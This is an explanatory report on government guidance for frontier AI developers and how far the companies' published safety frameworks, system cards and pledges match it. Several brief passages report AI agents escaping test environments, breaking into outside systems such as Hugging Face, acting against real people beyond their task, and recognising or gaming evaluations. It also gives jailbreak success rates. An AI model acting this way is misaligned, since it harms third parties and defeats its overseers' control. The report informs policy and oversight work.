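# Government guidance for frontier AI developers and how far published safety practices match it

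## What governments ask of frontier AI developers and what developers publish

Government guidance for frontier AI developers consists of official texts on how companies should test, secure and report on the most capable AI models. It began in 2023, when Britain and the United States approached the few companies then leading the field, and it now ranges from lists of suggestions to laws with fines. The companies publish documents about their own safety work. An outsider who wants to know whether a company does what governments recommend usually has to compare these documents with the official texts.

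### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. One example was Anthropic's Mythos, which reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own in spring 2026. The definition comes almost word for word from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), and applying it requires ranking the models first. Lawmakers have preferred a numerical threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, including any later fine-tuning. A company can estimate that figure before training starts, but it doesn't measure how capable the model is.

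An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the part of the British government that tests frontier models, evaluated models' cyber skills and found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older.

A *safeguard* is a technical or organisational measure meant to lower a risk, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon or a rule about which employees may copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains that the institute evaluates both models' capabilities and the safeguards against their misuse. These are different because a model that can explain how to do something dangerous may still refuse to. Refusals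 are not very robust, however. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a review that governments commissioned, found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. A company might decide that once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it will release the model only with stricter filters and tighter security. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models because their tests had failed to rule out that the models could give such help, although the tests had not shown that they could.

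*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. For example, engineers might let an unreleased model write and run code on the company's own systems. In 2023, the UK government listed harm at this stage as a possibility. By October 2026, the AI Security Institute was warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. Guidance that applies only from a model's release does not cover these earlier risks.

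### Five kinds of government text

The texts form a rough ladder, from a list that binds nobody to a statute that binds every company within its definitions.

| Kind of text | Example | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of practices | UK list of safety processes, 2023 | Officials, with advice from researchers and companies | Nobody | Nothing |
| Negotiated pledge | White House commitments, 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 | Governments and companies | Companies that sign, on their word alone | Criticism |
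| Technical guideline | Best practice for evaluations, 2026 | Government testing specialists | Nobody | Nothing, unless a binding text takes it up |
| Code with legal effect | EU code of practice, 2025 | Independent experts, after wide consultation | Companies that sign; the law behind it binds the rest too | Investigation and fines under that law |
| Statute | California's SB 53, 2025 | A legislature | Every developer that meets the definition | Civil penalties |

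The UK government described its list as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies, so a company can skip items without breaching anything. In a pledge, a named company promises something. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways that pledges can still fall short: a company can decline to join, join and change nothing, carry out only part of the pledge, or carry it out in a way that nobody can check.

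A technical guideline has about as much legal force as the list, but it is more precise. A company can pledge in one sentence to test its models, but somebody has to work out how to run a test whose result another laboratory would trust. Ten government institutes worked together on part of this, and their first joint guidance appeared with the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Guidelines can also gain force later. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", so they have to address a guideline once the industry accepts it.

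The EU code differs because it is backed by law. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must obey the EU's AI Act either way. For those that sign, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that don't sign must prove compliance another way, with more paperwork and less certainty about the outcome. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

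California's SB 53 binds the developers it covers whether or not they agree to it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The legislature set the topics the framework must cover but left the thresholds and safeguards to each company, so two developers can have quite different duties under the same act.

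Binding texts are not necessarily more demanding than voluntary ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine pledges, codes, bills and proposals up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest American bills failed while those that resembled existing industry practice passed. For example, the UK government included outside testing in its list in 2023. California's legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and the enacted law only requires large developers to disclose how far such evaluators were involved. Illinois later made outside evaluation compulsory.

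### What developers publish

A *safety framework* is a company's document on how it will identify, test for and manage severe risks. At least twelve companies had published or announced one by November 2025. Most contain plans for evaluations, capability thresholds, security measures for the model's weights, and responses that can include pausing development. A framework is good evidence of what a company intended when it published it, and critics can hold the company to it, but it doesn't show that anyone followed the plan. Bengio and colleagues found that many frameworks do not connect a given ability to the harm it might cause, which makes it hard to judge whether a threshold is set at the right level.

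A developer publishes a *system card* with a particular model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The card is the closest of the routine documents to a record of what the company did, because it contains results. However, the company chooses the tests and how much detail to give, and the studies that Bengio and colleagues reviewed found that evaluation reports omit so much that outsiders struggle to interpret them.

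California law requires every frontier developer to publish a *transparency report* when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive material, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

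An *incident report* is an account of something that went wrong. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had to write one about itself in August 2026, after AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people outside their task. The follow-up, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), describes the fixes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its tests. No framework or system card gives this kind of detail about a failure. A single report cannot show how often such events happen, because readers do not know how many similar events went unnoticed or unreported.

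Many incident reports will never be public. According to the text in AGORA, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will get an anonymised annual summary from January 2027.

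### How governments learn what models can do

Officials have to write guidance before the evidence is complete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the February edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, call this the "evidence dilemma" because early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for more evidence leaves people exposed to harm.

Companies know the most about their own models but have the most to lose from candour, so governments have begun to compel some disclosure. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). California's large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. *Trust but Verify*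 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the thinking behind the Californian law: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, government bodies check the claims, and the resulting record informs later policy.

Governments also run their own tests. By mid-2026 the American testing centre, CAISI, had agreements with five developers to examine models before release, and Britain's AISI had been doing similar work since 2023. These arrangements are voluntary, and AISI has no legal power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile AISI's access proved in September 2026, when the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. A reassuring test result is also weaker evidence of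 safety than it was a few years ago, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and some exploit loopholes in the tests.

Non-government research fills some of the gaps. One project invited the public to attack AI models with prompt injections, inputs designed to bypass safeguards, and collected more than 60,000 successful attempts.

Incidents also provide evidence, even when no one thought to run the right test, but it comes late and does not always reach the right people. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steers AI Act work in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

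### Asked for, promised, documented, done

Debates about whether companies "follow" guidance tend to conflate four questions: whether a government asked for the practice, whether the company promised it, whether the company's public documents describe it, and whether the company did it.

In a hypothetical example, three companies respond to a government guideline recommending that developers give independent testers access to a new model and wait for their findings before launch.

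- Alder promises the test in its safety framework, and its system card reports that outside experts examined the model. In fact they had two days with an earlier version, and Alder launched before they had finished.
- Birch promises nothing and publishes nothing, because its contract with the testers is confidential. The testers had six weeks, and Birch fixed two serious faults that they found.
- Cedar signs a pledge to arrange such tests, arranges none and never mentions the subject again.

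Of the three companies, only Birch did what the guideline recommends, but it fails on promise and documentation. Alder passes on both but fails on conduct. Someone who has only the public documents will rank Alder first and find no difference between the published test records of Birch and Cedar.

SB 53 does not require outside tests, but if Alder were a large developer in California, the law would make the promise in its own framework a legal duty, and its misleading system card might be a second violation. However, the advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says the act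 yields "disclosure of intentions" where the risk calls for verified compliance.

### How researchers score the documents

Most attempts to measure how well companies match a government text follow the same procedure, and Wang and colleagues document theirs in unusual detail. They split the eight commitments that companies made to the White House into 30 *indicators*, each a yes-or-no question drawn from the text. One, paraphrased, is "Does the company use outside red-teamers?" (red-teamers are people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). They then gathered what each of 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, press coverage and outside analysis. Two scorers separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator and justified each score with a quotation. A company's total is its share of the available points, so 18 out of 30 is 60%.

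These percentages are less exact than they look. The two scorers agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 75.6%, before the whole team discussed the rest. Random guessing between two answers would produce agreement about half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on interpretation. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. The totals also depend on how the commitments were split into indicators. Public reporting has seven and the security of model weights has three, so public reporting counts for more than twice as much in the total, although the White House did not set that weighting.

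*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 deliberately weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Because the criteria come from those fields rather than from government commitments, a company can keep every promise it made to a government and still score badly.

The main limit of both methods is that a lack of published evidence does not prove that a company did nothing. In the White House study, a 0 means only that the search did not find sufficient evidence. The company may have done the work without disclosing it, as Birch did. With one exception, the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues defend the approach because the promises were public and companies control what they disclose. This defence is weakest on security, where companies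 have a good reason not to disclose exactly how they guard their models, so a low score there is hardest to interpret.

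## The UK's 2023 list of safety processes and six companies' replies

In September 2023, Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to leading AI companies asking them to set out their safety policies. The government was preparing the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their replies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of what such policies might contain. A seventh company, Inflection, joined late, and the comparisons below do not include it.

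At least some of the replies are older than the list. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* contains answers that the company had sent in a letter of 5 October. Officials shared the list with the companies before publication, but their request had been about broad areas of safety. Google DeepMind (2023) mentioned seven such areas, while Anthropic and Microsoft answered under nine.

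### What the government drew on

Officials collected both practices that some companies already followed and practices that researchers had only proposed. They thanked ten outside contributors, including the RAND Corporation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic acknowledged at the summit that the Center had first suggested responsible scaling policies. Six of the nine processes came from the pledges that leading companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

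The UK government published the evidence about the technology in a companion paper, *Frontier AI*, a day before the list. Between April and September 2023, GO-Science, the government's science office, consulted more than 50 experts for an annex to the paper. A panel that included Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Paul Christiano commented on the paper without endorsing it, and the government said the paper did not represent official policy.

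The paper's central finding was that scores on broad tests rose fairly steadily with the computing power used in training, which developers had increased by a factor of 55 million over a decade, but nobody could reliably forecast which particular abilities a larger model would gain. Users often discovered abilities that tests before release had missed, and better prompts or tools could cheaply extend a model afterwards. These are good reasons to test repeatedly, and the list accordingly includes testing earlier models before training a new one, testing the new model at checkpoints during training, and testing it again after release. The evidence on severe harm was weaker. The paper acknowledged that some experts thought the risks were overstated, and it described the AI agents of the time as mostly failing at their tasks.

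### Nine processes, 42 practices

The list groups 42 practices under nine headings, which the government calls processes. Six of these processes, numbered 2 to 7 below, overlap with the White House pledges.

| Process | Practices | An example of what a company would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Prepare to pause training if a model becomes dangerous before safeguards are ready |
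| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Give outside testers enough time and a version of the model without its safeguards |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Tell the government about a model before training it |
| 4. Security controls, including for model weights | 8 | Screen staff and contractors according to their role |
| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Accept outsiders' reports of ways around the safeguards |
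| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Explore watermarks that survive attempts to remove them |
| 7. Research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Build defensive tools before releasing the system |
| 8. Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | Be able to withdraw a model quickly, and rehearse doing so |
| 9. Data input controls and audits | 4 | Look for information about weapons in the training data |

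The UK government called the document a menu and declined to recommend any particular combination of policies. It left companies to judge which practices suited them and warned that some might be infeasible or undesirable. In its press release, it said that nobody had yet established best practice for frontier AI.

### Responsible capability scaling

In the most ambitious process, a company decides in advance what to do if its next model turns out to be dangerous, for example by making serious cyberattacks much easier.

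The company would begin with a *risk assessment* before training, because even an unreleased model can leak or be stolen. It would draw on tests of earlier models, outside expertise and forecasts, and repeat the assessment before release.

Next the company would set a *risk threshold*, the level of risk at which it must act. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. The company might choose "breaks into our simulated network in more than one attempt in ten". Since models can improve abruptly, it could also start acting at a lower buffer, say one in twenty. Officials admitted that 2023's tests would miss some risks, so the company would also have to weigh surprising results and expert forecasts.

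For each threshold, the company would commit to particular *mitigations* and not proceed without them. It might tighten security before letting its own staff use the model, and check customers' identities before selling access. It would then assess the remaining risk, because the planned mitigations might not be enough. It would release the model first in ways it could reverse, and publish the weights last, if at all, because it could not recall them.

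If the model crossed the threshold before the mitigations were ready, the company would pause training or reduce access. A pause is expensive, so the government suggested that companies make contingency plans and warn customers that they might lose access. It also suggested that companies tell the authorities when a model reaches a threshold and again before deployment, have the board approve the policy, and name the people accountable for key decisions.

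Only Anthropic had published such a policy by the time of the summit. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes AI Safety Levels modelled on the rules for handling dangerous biological material. The company placed its current models at level 2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but give no more useful help than a search engine. Level 3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic committed to pausing whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level, but had not yet defined level 4.

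The thresholds were the weakest part of Anthropic's policy. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, compared the policy with the government's more detailed recommendations on scaling, concentrating on seven they thought essential. They praised its commitment to pause but argued that experts could easily disagree about what counts as a "significant increase" in risk, so nobody could verify whether a model had reached level 3.

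The researchers also calculated what one of Anthropic's tentative definitions of level 4 would mean. Under that definition, a model reaches level 4 when AI becomes the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons, which implies that the risk from AI is at least as large as the risk from everything else. One estimate puts the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster that kills more than 1,000 people, without AI, at over 1 in 100. The highest limit the researchers found in other industries for accidents of that size was 1 in 10,000 a year, so Anthropic's threshold was about 100 times higher. The threshold would also rise with the risk from other sources. If that risk reached 10% a year, AI would have to reach 10% too before the stricter rules applied. The comparison with other industries is rough, since the researchers applied their limit to a model's risk before any safeguards,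 and the risk in actual use could be much lower.

### Reporting to governments and the public

The government wanted developers to share information about their companies as a whole: how they assess risks, who makes decisions, and any safety incidents or near misses. It also wanted information about particular models, in three stages.

Before training, a company would tell the authorities roughly what it planned to build, how much computing power it would use, who would supply it, and why experiments with smaller models suggested that the risk was acceptable. During training, it would report test results, including any dangerous abilities it had not expected. At release, it would describe the model's risks and safeguards, how long its tests took, how independent the testers were, and what access they had. Such a report would have shown that Alder, the hypothetical company in the previous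 section, gave its testers two days with an earlier version.

Governments would receive the full information, other developers a limited version and the public a summary, because a detailed account of how to draw out a dangerous ability could help an attacker. But in October 2023, governments had hardly anyone to receive the full version. Officials conceded that they were still working out which institutions should receive it and that this limited what companies could share. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute only the day before.

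### What the companies sent back

Google DeepMind was still preparing its approach to capability scaling. It said it was exploring an idea in which staff would assign each model to a risk category before training, check during training that the model was not exceeding its predicted performance, and let an expert committee decide afterwards whether to relax the safeguards.

OpenAI (2023) was also still writing its policy, but its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. The board did not decide whether to train a model. Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy and asked them to read the two replies together.

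Meta relied heavily on its White House pledges and on documents it had already released with its Llama 2 model. It argued that publishing models openly lets many outsiders find and fix flaws in the models. The government had accepted that this could be true of low-risk models, but noted that a developer who releases the weights loses most of the tools for preventing misuse.

OpenAI later edited its reply. The version that readers quoted in October used the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy" for the coming policy. A later copy uses "Preparedness Framework", the name under which OpenAI (2023) published a first version on 18 December. The change is small, but anyone who scores the reply now is using a slightly different text from the one quoted in October.

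### The Leverhulme review

Researchers led from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge scored the six replies against the list within five days of publication. Fifteen assessors gave each company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for one it "maybe" met and 0 for a failure, so the maximum across the 42 practices was 84 (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*). The points below are calculated from the published percentages.

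| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | Capability scaling policy not yet published |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | Capability scaling left to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | Capability scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | Security of weights, and misuse |

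Anthropic earned 82% of the points, but the reviewers reported this as a share of practices, concluding that no company met more than 82% of them. Anthropic's 69 points could come from clearly meeting 34 practices, maybe meeting one and failing seven, or from clearly meeting 27, maybe meeting 15 and failing none. It therefore clearly met between 64% and 81% of the practices. OpenAI finished one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, a gap that an assessor could close by changing a single "maybe" to "meets".

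No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data or that of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model rapidly. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments either, which is unsurprising given how few systems existed for receiving it.

Every company met "Conduct research to advance AI safety". The reviewers suspected that the government had worded this practice too broadly and recommended tightening it. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the practice sets no minimum amount of research. But every company may also have met it because such research is common, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

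The reviewers described their work as rapid, published the scoring spreadsheet and invited readers to try other scores. At least two people checked each score, although the review does not report how often they agreed. All practices count equally, so preparing to pause a dangerous training run is worth the same 2 points as exploring a database of AI-generated content. The title is harsher than the government's text warrants, because officials presented the practices as options and said that best practice did not yet exist.

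A more basic problem is that the companies were answering a minister's questions about broad areas, but the reviewers marked them on 42 specific practices. Anthropic lost most of its points because, in the reviewers' own judgement, it had taken the question about data to mean only its users' data. Its score on that process is therefore poor evidence of how it selects or audits training data. The format also favours fluent answers. Anderson-Samways and colleagues looked more closely at the subject on which Anthropic had scored best, and found that its policy promised to alert governments only in an extreme emergency and postponed outside verification of test results until level 4.

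The top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the middle. Two other readers, Nate Soares and Matthew Gray, ranked the same replies by how good they thought the policies were. Both put Amazon fifth and Meta last, and both put Anthropic first or tied with OpenAI. They initially disagreed about Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Gray, who had read the replies more closely, then persuaded Soares that Google DeepMind's was better. Gray doubted that such documents could support a serious evaluation. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, but he could not say whether the difference mattered or what a company that named no figure might pay. He thought a real assessment would have to include the companies' track records.

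### Did the list leave out independent risk assessment?

Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the danger of AI more capable than humans, and he favours indefinitely halting progress towards such AI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he called most of the government's requests fine but said some things were "glaringly missing, like independent risk assessments".

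Soares proposed having panels of independent actuaries, who assess risks for insurers, estimate how much danger each company was creating, separately from the value of its products. Governments could use the estimates to decide whether to let a company continue, or in principle to charge it a premium payable to the people it put at risk. Without such panels, he argued, the public has to take each company's word that it is being careful enough.

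The full list contains more outside scrutiny than this criticism suggests. It includes independent evaluations, especially before release, by testers who have enough time, can retrain the model and have access to a version without safeguards. It also includes outside audits of training data and verification that a company is carrying out its scaling policy as intended. Soares quoted the government's one-sentence summaries of the nine processes, which barely mention these checks.

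Part of his objection still applies. Under the list, outsiders can test what a model does and check whether a company has kept to its own policy, but the company still estimates the overall risk and decides how much is acceptable. The government suggested that companies consult outsiders on the thresholds and inform the authorities when a model reaches one. It did not propose that anyone else make the estimate or have the power to stop the company. An outside auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its policy even if the policy allowed far too much risk.

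### What became of the list

The government said the list would need regular updates, but it seems not to have made any. In May 2026 the list's web page still showed only the original date of 27 October 2023, although officials had updated the companion paper in April 2025. The AI Security Institute has since published new British guidance in separate documents.

Outside testing was the first idea on the list that companies agreed to support. On the summit's second day, ten governments and the European Union discussed safety testing with companies including Mistral and xAI, which had not taken part in the October exercise. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the governments recognised a growing role in making sure that external evaluations take place. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the companies agreed to support independent testing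 of their next models. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) was still reporting progress on "voluntary commitments" made at Bletchley.

Companies continued to work on capability scaling after 2023. More of them published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how new legislation increasingly bases reporting duties on these frameworks. OpenAI, whose policy was unfinished when it replied to Donelan, now also publishes a governance framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU code.

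## Company pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Six of the nine processes on the UK list came from commitments that American companies had made three months earlier. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024 after launching Apple Intelligence. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

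### The eight commitments of 2023

The White House set out the commitments in a three-page document. The table shows how many yes-or-no indicators Wang and colleagues drew from each commitment, and how the 16 signatories scored on average at the end of 2024.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find weaknesses | 3 | 35% |
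| 2. Information sharing | Exchange information about dangerous abilities with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | Guard unreleased weights against theft and leaks | 3 | 17% or 23% (explained below) |
| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarks and provenance | Make AI-generated sound and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
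| 6. Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Study AI safety, protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education about AI | 3 | 35% |

The commitments vary widely in detail. The red-teaming commitment lists the risks that testers must examine, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself. In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally" to protecting children, without saying what that involves. Even the red-teaming commitment has a large gap, because its promise of outside testing covers only major public releases. A company could use a powerful model internally for months without having to arrange outside testing.

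In July 2023, the commitments applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then available. In September, the White House also changed the threshold to the signing company's own best model.

Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 on some measure of ability and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company then builds one that scores 70, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. The change gave duties to companies behind the leaders. It also meant that these duties did not depend on the level of danger, since a company with weak models took on the same ones as a company with the strongest. Neither wording covered models already on the market.

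### From a promise to a percentage

The commitment on model weights shows how the scoring works. It contains three promises, and Wang and colleagues turned each into an indicator:

- Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment?
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats?
- Does it restrict access to staff who need the weights for their jobs?

OpenAI's public documents up to 31 December 2024 described a secure environment and access restrictions, but no insider-threat programme. OpenAI therefore earned two of the three points, or 67%. Across all eight commitments it earned 25 of 30 points, or 83.3%, the highest score in the study.

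The study gives two different average scores for security of model weights, and either one makes it the lowest-scoring commitment. The average is 17% in the summary, with 11 companies at zero, and 23% in the detailed score table, with ten at zero. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which gets all three points in the table and none in the summary. The overall average of 53% includes Palantir's three points, but removing them would lower it by less than one percentage point.

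### What the 16 companies scored

The points below come from the detailed table.

| Joined | Points out of 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, Amazon 20, Meta 20, Inflection 11 | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 16, Nvidia 15, Salesforce 15, Palantir 14, Cohere 13, Scale AI 12, Adobe 11, Stability AI 11 | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 4 | 13% |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but none showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their models. Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had the least time to produce evidence.

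Wang and colleagues found that early signatories scored higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. These are almost the same finding, because the Forum's six members are every company that signed in July 2023 except Inflection. The six averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. One indicator gives a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most companies that earned this point did so through the Forum. This slightly favours the members, but the point adds only about 3 percentage points to a company's score, so it explains little of the gap.

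The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores are due more to which companies signed first than to any changes caused by signing. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot measure the effect of the pledges.

### What the scores cannot show

A company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it, since only the sixth commitment promised public reporting. Secrecy is easiest to defend for model weights, but Wang and colleagues note that for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it. They conclude that other companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

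A commitment that doesn't apply to a company can lower its score in one part of the study and raise it in another. Some signatories barely train models of their own, so a zero for protecting model weights is weak evidence of how careful they are. Eight companies made no models that generate sound or images but received full marks on the four watermark indicators, which cover identifying such material. Those four points are worth 13 percentage points of a company's total. A company with 11 out of 30 points, including those four, scores 37%, but it would score 27% (7 out of 26) if the watermark indicators were excluded.

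The scorers also credited a company for good steps even when its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. On other points, the scorers judged evidence more strictly than the companies did. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws as evidence that it had kept the fourth commitment, but it received no credit because it did not say that the rewards covered its AI systems.

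### Three recommendations for better pledges

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make future commitments precise, meaning that each one states its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. "Protect children" meets neither requirement, but a company could meet both by pledging to "test every new model for its ability to produce sexual images of children, and publish the failure rate."

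They also want commitments to be *targeted* at particular companies or industry roles, such as training models or selling access to them. The White House partly did this in 2024, when it negotiated pledges against sexual images made without consent. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms.

Finally, the researchers suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, stating what it did for each commitment, so that the public can verify that it kept them. They praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its actions alongside its promises, though the page contains only Anthropic's own account.

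### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general and doesn't refer to a particular level of ability.

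The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. All of their companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign in 2026.

The text followed several incidents in which AI models had broken out of tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The Straits Times (2026), in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll nine days before the signing, 73% of respondents worried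 that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The agreement is about a page long, plus signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of its wording, which describes four layers of "controls and audits":

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company ensures that its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
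2. *An internal team.* Staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

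Suppose an AI agent finds a way onto the internet during a test. Under the first layer, monitoring software should detect this and staff should stop the agent. The internal team would check that the software was switched on and that somebody responded to its warning. The external auditor might stage a similar escape to see whether the controls catch it. If they don't, the board committee would hear about the failure from someone other than the people responsible for it.

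The 2026 controls go further than the 2023 red-teaming commitment, which promised outside tests for public releases, because they also apply during training. Controls that started only at release would have come too late for the escapes Anthropic reported, which began in test environments.

### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement creates no legal duties and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

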